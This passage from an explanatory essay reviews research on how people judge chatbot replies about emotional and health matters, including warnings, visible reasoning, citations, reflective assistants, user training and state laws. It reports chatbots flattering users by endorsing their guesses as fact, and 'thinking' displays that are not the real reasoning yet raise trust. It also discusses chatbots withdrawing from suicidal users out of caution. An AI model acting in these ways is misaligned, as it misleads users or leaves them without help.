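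The results may differ because the political chatbots mostly argued against the participant, who could resist by keeping her own opinion. A sycophantic chatbot repeats the user's opinion. The woman whose sister isn't answering could distrust the chatbot completely and still believe that her sister is punishing her, because she believed it before she asked.

People may also discount flattery without being warned about it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people AI advice across 30 decision settings. The advice was sycophantic, yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. The results suggest that users correct for sycophancy on average but are still influenced by advice that is more sycophantic than usual.

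Discounting every reply for a chatbot's average level of flattery doesn't show a user which replies are flattery. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) used a mathematical model to simulate a perfectly rational user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic. The user soon recognized an extremely sycophantic chatbot, but a less extreme one could still make her confident in a false belief.

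Longer warnings don't seem to solve the problem. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed some of 500 US adults a series of cards about LLM risks, with examples from health conversations. The rest saw only the usual one-line disclaimer. The cards lowered trust from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, but people felt no more confident about deciding when to rely on an LLM. The cards also shifted people towards ordinary web search for medical questions, but people still preferred the LLM for emotional companionship. Perhaps someone who wants company doesn't worry much about factual errors. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the cards helped people judge replies more accurately.

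### Expressed doubt and visible reasoning

A chatbot can also express doubt within the reply. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a finding that people are less likely to accept wrong answers that include a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depends on the wording. Hedging every reply would work like a general warning. A hedge is more useful when it shows which claim is uncertain, as in "She may blame you, or she may be barely coping herself", but this requires the model to identify which of its claims are guesses.

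Many chatbots now display a few lines of "thinking" before they answer. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested these displays on emotional topics. Each of the 234 participants told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a recent situation that had upset them. Before the advice appeared, some saw lines about emotional support, some saw lines about expert knowledge, and the rest saw nothing. The emotional lines raised perceived empathy from 46 to 56 out of 100 and warmth from 4.0 to 4.7 out of 7. The expert lines raised ratings of understanding and trust from 62 to 72 out of 100.

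The researchers generated these lines with a separate prompt that asked for the chatbot's values and intentions, so the lines did not show how it had arrived at its advice. The instructions for the advice itself were the same in every group. One participant, who felt guilty about seeing too little of their parents, was promised "evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies" in the display and advised to set aside time each week for calls or visits. Another participant wrote that the display "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources". The display gave people a reason to trust the advice whether or not it was good.

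Longer reasoning might be more informative. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using difficult science and maths questions, half of which the AI had answered wrongly. Each group had 25 people, who earned a bonus for judging the answers correctly. The last two columns of the table are recalculated from the published rates.

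| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. By this calculation, the full reasoning helped just as much, but people who read it were also more willing to accept any answer. Each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so even the difference between seeing the arguments for and against and seeing no explanation could be due to chance.

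Gaps in an AI's reasoning are also hard to spot. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people an AI's reasoning about a moral situation and asked whether it contained an error. People flagged 69% of explanations that contradicted themselves, 66% of those with invented details, 39% of those that left out a crucial step and 15.5% of sound ones. These rates give a *d′* of about 1.5 for contradictions but only 0.75 for omissions. Omissions were also the most common flaw in the reasoning that models produced on their own, and they are common in chatbots' replies about suicide, so users may have the most trouble spotting common faults. A confident tone made people less likely to flag errors but did not change how much they said they trusted the system.

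The evidence on citing sources is mixed. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. However, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that physicians who had been right on their own switched to the AI's wrong answer 65% of the time when they thought a cited source supported it, and 8% of the time otherwise. The researchers did not assign that support at random, so the answers may have differed in other ways. Sources also can't answer some personal questions, such as why a woman's sister is silent.

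### Prompts to reflect, and the other person's side

An assistant could ask questions instead of giving answers. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports a trial of this idea by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company. The trial involved 3,793 British and American adults, 750 of them in the group with this kind of "reflective" assistant. The tasks were decision puzzles and a moral dilemma, and none concerned the participants' own feelings.

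In one puzzle, people had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then learned that a better room was free. Without AI, those who had paid a large fee were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel room than those who had paid a small deposit, although neither group could get the money back. An assistant that gave direct advice cut this gap to 16 points, while the reflective assistant made no significant difference. In the moral dilemma about killing one person to save five, people with the reflective assistant answered two versions more consistently, but only when they saw them in one order. Greater consistency isn't necessarily better judgement in this case, since pushing a man to his death may differ morally from diverting a train.

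The direct assistant helped with the hotel puzzle because its advice was sound. In a puzzle about magazine subscriptions, it gave incoherent advice and made people more susceptible to a marketing trick. A reflective assistant can avoid this danger by giving no verdict, but BIT did not test whether reflection helps people reject a bad verdict from another source. Only 65% of people who started with the reflective assistant finished, compared with 70% with the direct assistant and 94% without AI, so most of the dropout probably came from having to wait for a chatbot.

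Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring judgement by asking 204 people whether statements on divisive topics were logically sound. People recognised flawed statements better when an AI asked them questions than when it gave them explanations. But the AI in the study always had the right answer to work from, which a chatbot given only one side of a quarrel lacks.

Presenting the other person's side fits the woman's problem best, but researchers have hardly tested it. In an earlier experiment, a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives did no better than a sycophantic one at getting users to consider the other person's view. A chatbot that hasn't heard from the sister also has to guess at her side, so if it confidently explained that she was overwhelmed by grief, it would be replacing one guess with another.

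### Teaching people what to look for

No published trial seems to have taught people to recognise poor emotional replies and then measured both how many they caught and how many good replies they wrongly rejected. The closest example, from a very different field, is *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), which reports that training made analysts better at telling real images from AI-generated ones. It also reviews earlier training with pictures of faces, which helped people spot fakes but made them reject more real photographs.

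A lesson that only told people that chatbots flatter them could easily have the same side effect. Showing them pairs of similar sentences might instead teach them to recognise when a chatbot endorses their interpretation. For example, "It hurts when she doesn't reply" acknowledges a feeling, while "She is shutting you out" states a motive as fact.

Training can also aim to improve the chatbot's replies by changing how people ask questions. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, taught some of 60 people to leave their own assumptions out of their questions and to ask the chatbot for criticism. Participants then used GPT-4o to help rank items by their usefulness in a survival situation. The chatbot repeated their mistakes about as often as before. It copied the exact positions of wrong items less, but their final rankings did not improve significantly.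 The comparison group had also watched a video about sycophancy, so the result applies only to the extra training. A woman whose three messages have gone unanswered could still try asking "What might explain three unanswered messages?" instead of "Is she punishing me?"

Other lessons are about when to use a chatbot at all. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, recruited Australians without a university education to test two short lessons about asking ChatGPT health questions. Those who saw an animation were less inclined to ask ChatGPT higher-risk questions than those who saw still images (2.42 versus 2.69 out of 5). This could keep people away from some bad answers, but it doesn't help them judge the answers they get.

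### Second opinions and checklists

A friend who knows the sister can supply facts that no chatbot has, but not every user has such a friend. A second chatbot is always available, but if the woman gives it the same account, it will also have only her side. It may be more useful to paste in the first chatbot's reply and ask which sentences state a guess as fact. Language models given a full rubric agreed with trained annotators about endorsement more closely than lay readers did, so they may be good at this narrower task. Nobody appears to have tested whether users make better decisions after such a check.

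Professional bodies mostly give general advice on using chatbots. In November 2025, the American Psychological Association warned in a health advisory against using chatbots as a substitute for a qualified professional. That is sensible advice for people who can get an appointment, but it doesn't help them judge which of two replies to believe.

Parks' criteria come closer to a checklist. They cover whether a chatbot is ethical, safe and accessible, follows the evidence and converses skilfully. A company or health service could test a chatbot against them, but a user would struggle to apply them to one reply. To check whether advice follows the evidence, the user would already need to know the evidence. A patient quoted in the paper knew therapy well enough to ask chatbots for the right things, but "would never trust these chatbots in the hands of the average consumer".

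### Catching bad replies before users see them

Reducing the number of bad replies can protect people however well they judge. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's replies are poor, and a user accepts 80% of the poor ones and 90% of the good ones. She will accept a poor reply 16% of the time she asks. If the developer halves the number of poor replies, this falls to 8%. She could also reach 8% by becoming more suspicious, without getting better at telling replies apart. But she would then have to accept only 40% of poor replies, and her acceptance of good ones would fall to about 57%.

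Independent tests such as DistressBench can show which chatbots need this work. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests giving the public simple summaries of how well a system is likely to perform, because few people can interpret a benchmark score. A summary could help someone choose a chatbot or decide how suspicious to be, but it would not show them which replies are bad.

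The tests also have weaknesses. Parks points out that simulated users must write as real ones do, and that testers need to run a long conversation many times because it can go in so many directions. Expert judges also change their criteria as they see more replies. Developers therefore have to keep revising a rubric against real conversations, ideally with patients among the raters.

*Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026) describes an automated system that scores individual replies and repairs the weak or unsafe ones. Such a system can catch only the faults its designers built it to detect.

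### What Illinois and California require

*Ask ChatGPT* (2025) notes that some US states have banned the use of AI in mental health therapy. Illinois did so in August 2025, with immediate effect. Its law allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, and they may use AI for administrative and supporting tasks but not to make therapeutic decisions. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so it may well not cover a general chatbot that a grieving person confides in.

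California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts that includes referring the user to a crisis service. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. In July 2027, operators are due to begin making annual reports to the state on crisis referrals.

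California's law imposes two main duties, a disclosure and a crisis procedure. The disclosure leaves users to draw their own conclusions, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that a very similar label had no detectable effect. The crisis procedure can help even users who don't know that a reply without a helpline would have been a poor one.

### The case against outside standards

Any such standard has to settle questions on which experts disagree, and more training for the experts may not help. Jafari and colleagues think more practice might have made their psychiatrists' scores look more consistent without bringing their outlooks closer. A regulator who adopted the strictest psychiatrist's view would have failed most replies for lacking a disclaimer. The evaluators of the repair system agreed on more than 90% of ratings for every quality they judged, but they only had to separate adequate replies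 from inadequate ones. The figure is also not corrected for chance agreement.

Standards can also make chatbots too cautious. A company that can be punished for a harmful reply but not for a useless one has a reason to make its chatbot withdraw whenever someone mentions suicide. Some people may have no other help. The patient in Parks' paper described the alternative to AI therapy as "to receive nothing". Parks and colleagues, who had a commercial stake, argue that withholding these tools may be riskier than offering them.

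Defenders of standards can answer much of this. A standard can cover only the failures that nearly all clinicians recognise and let developers decide how to use disclaimers. It can also list withdrawing from a suicidal user as a failure. Without a standard, developers decide what makes a reply good, often based on users' ratings.

This answer works better for crises than for quarrels. A ban on AI therapy removes good replies along with bad ones, regardless of what is in the standard. A standard limited to what clinicians agree on would not cover whether the sister was cruel, so the woman would still have to judge that herself.
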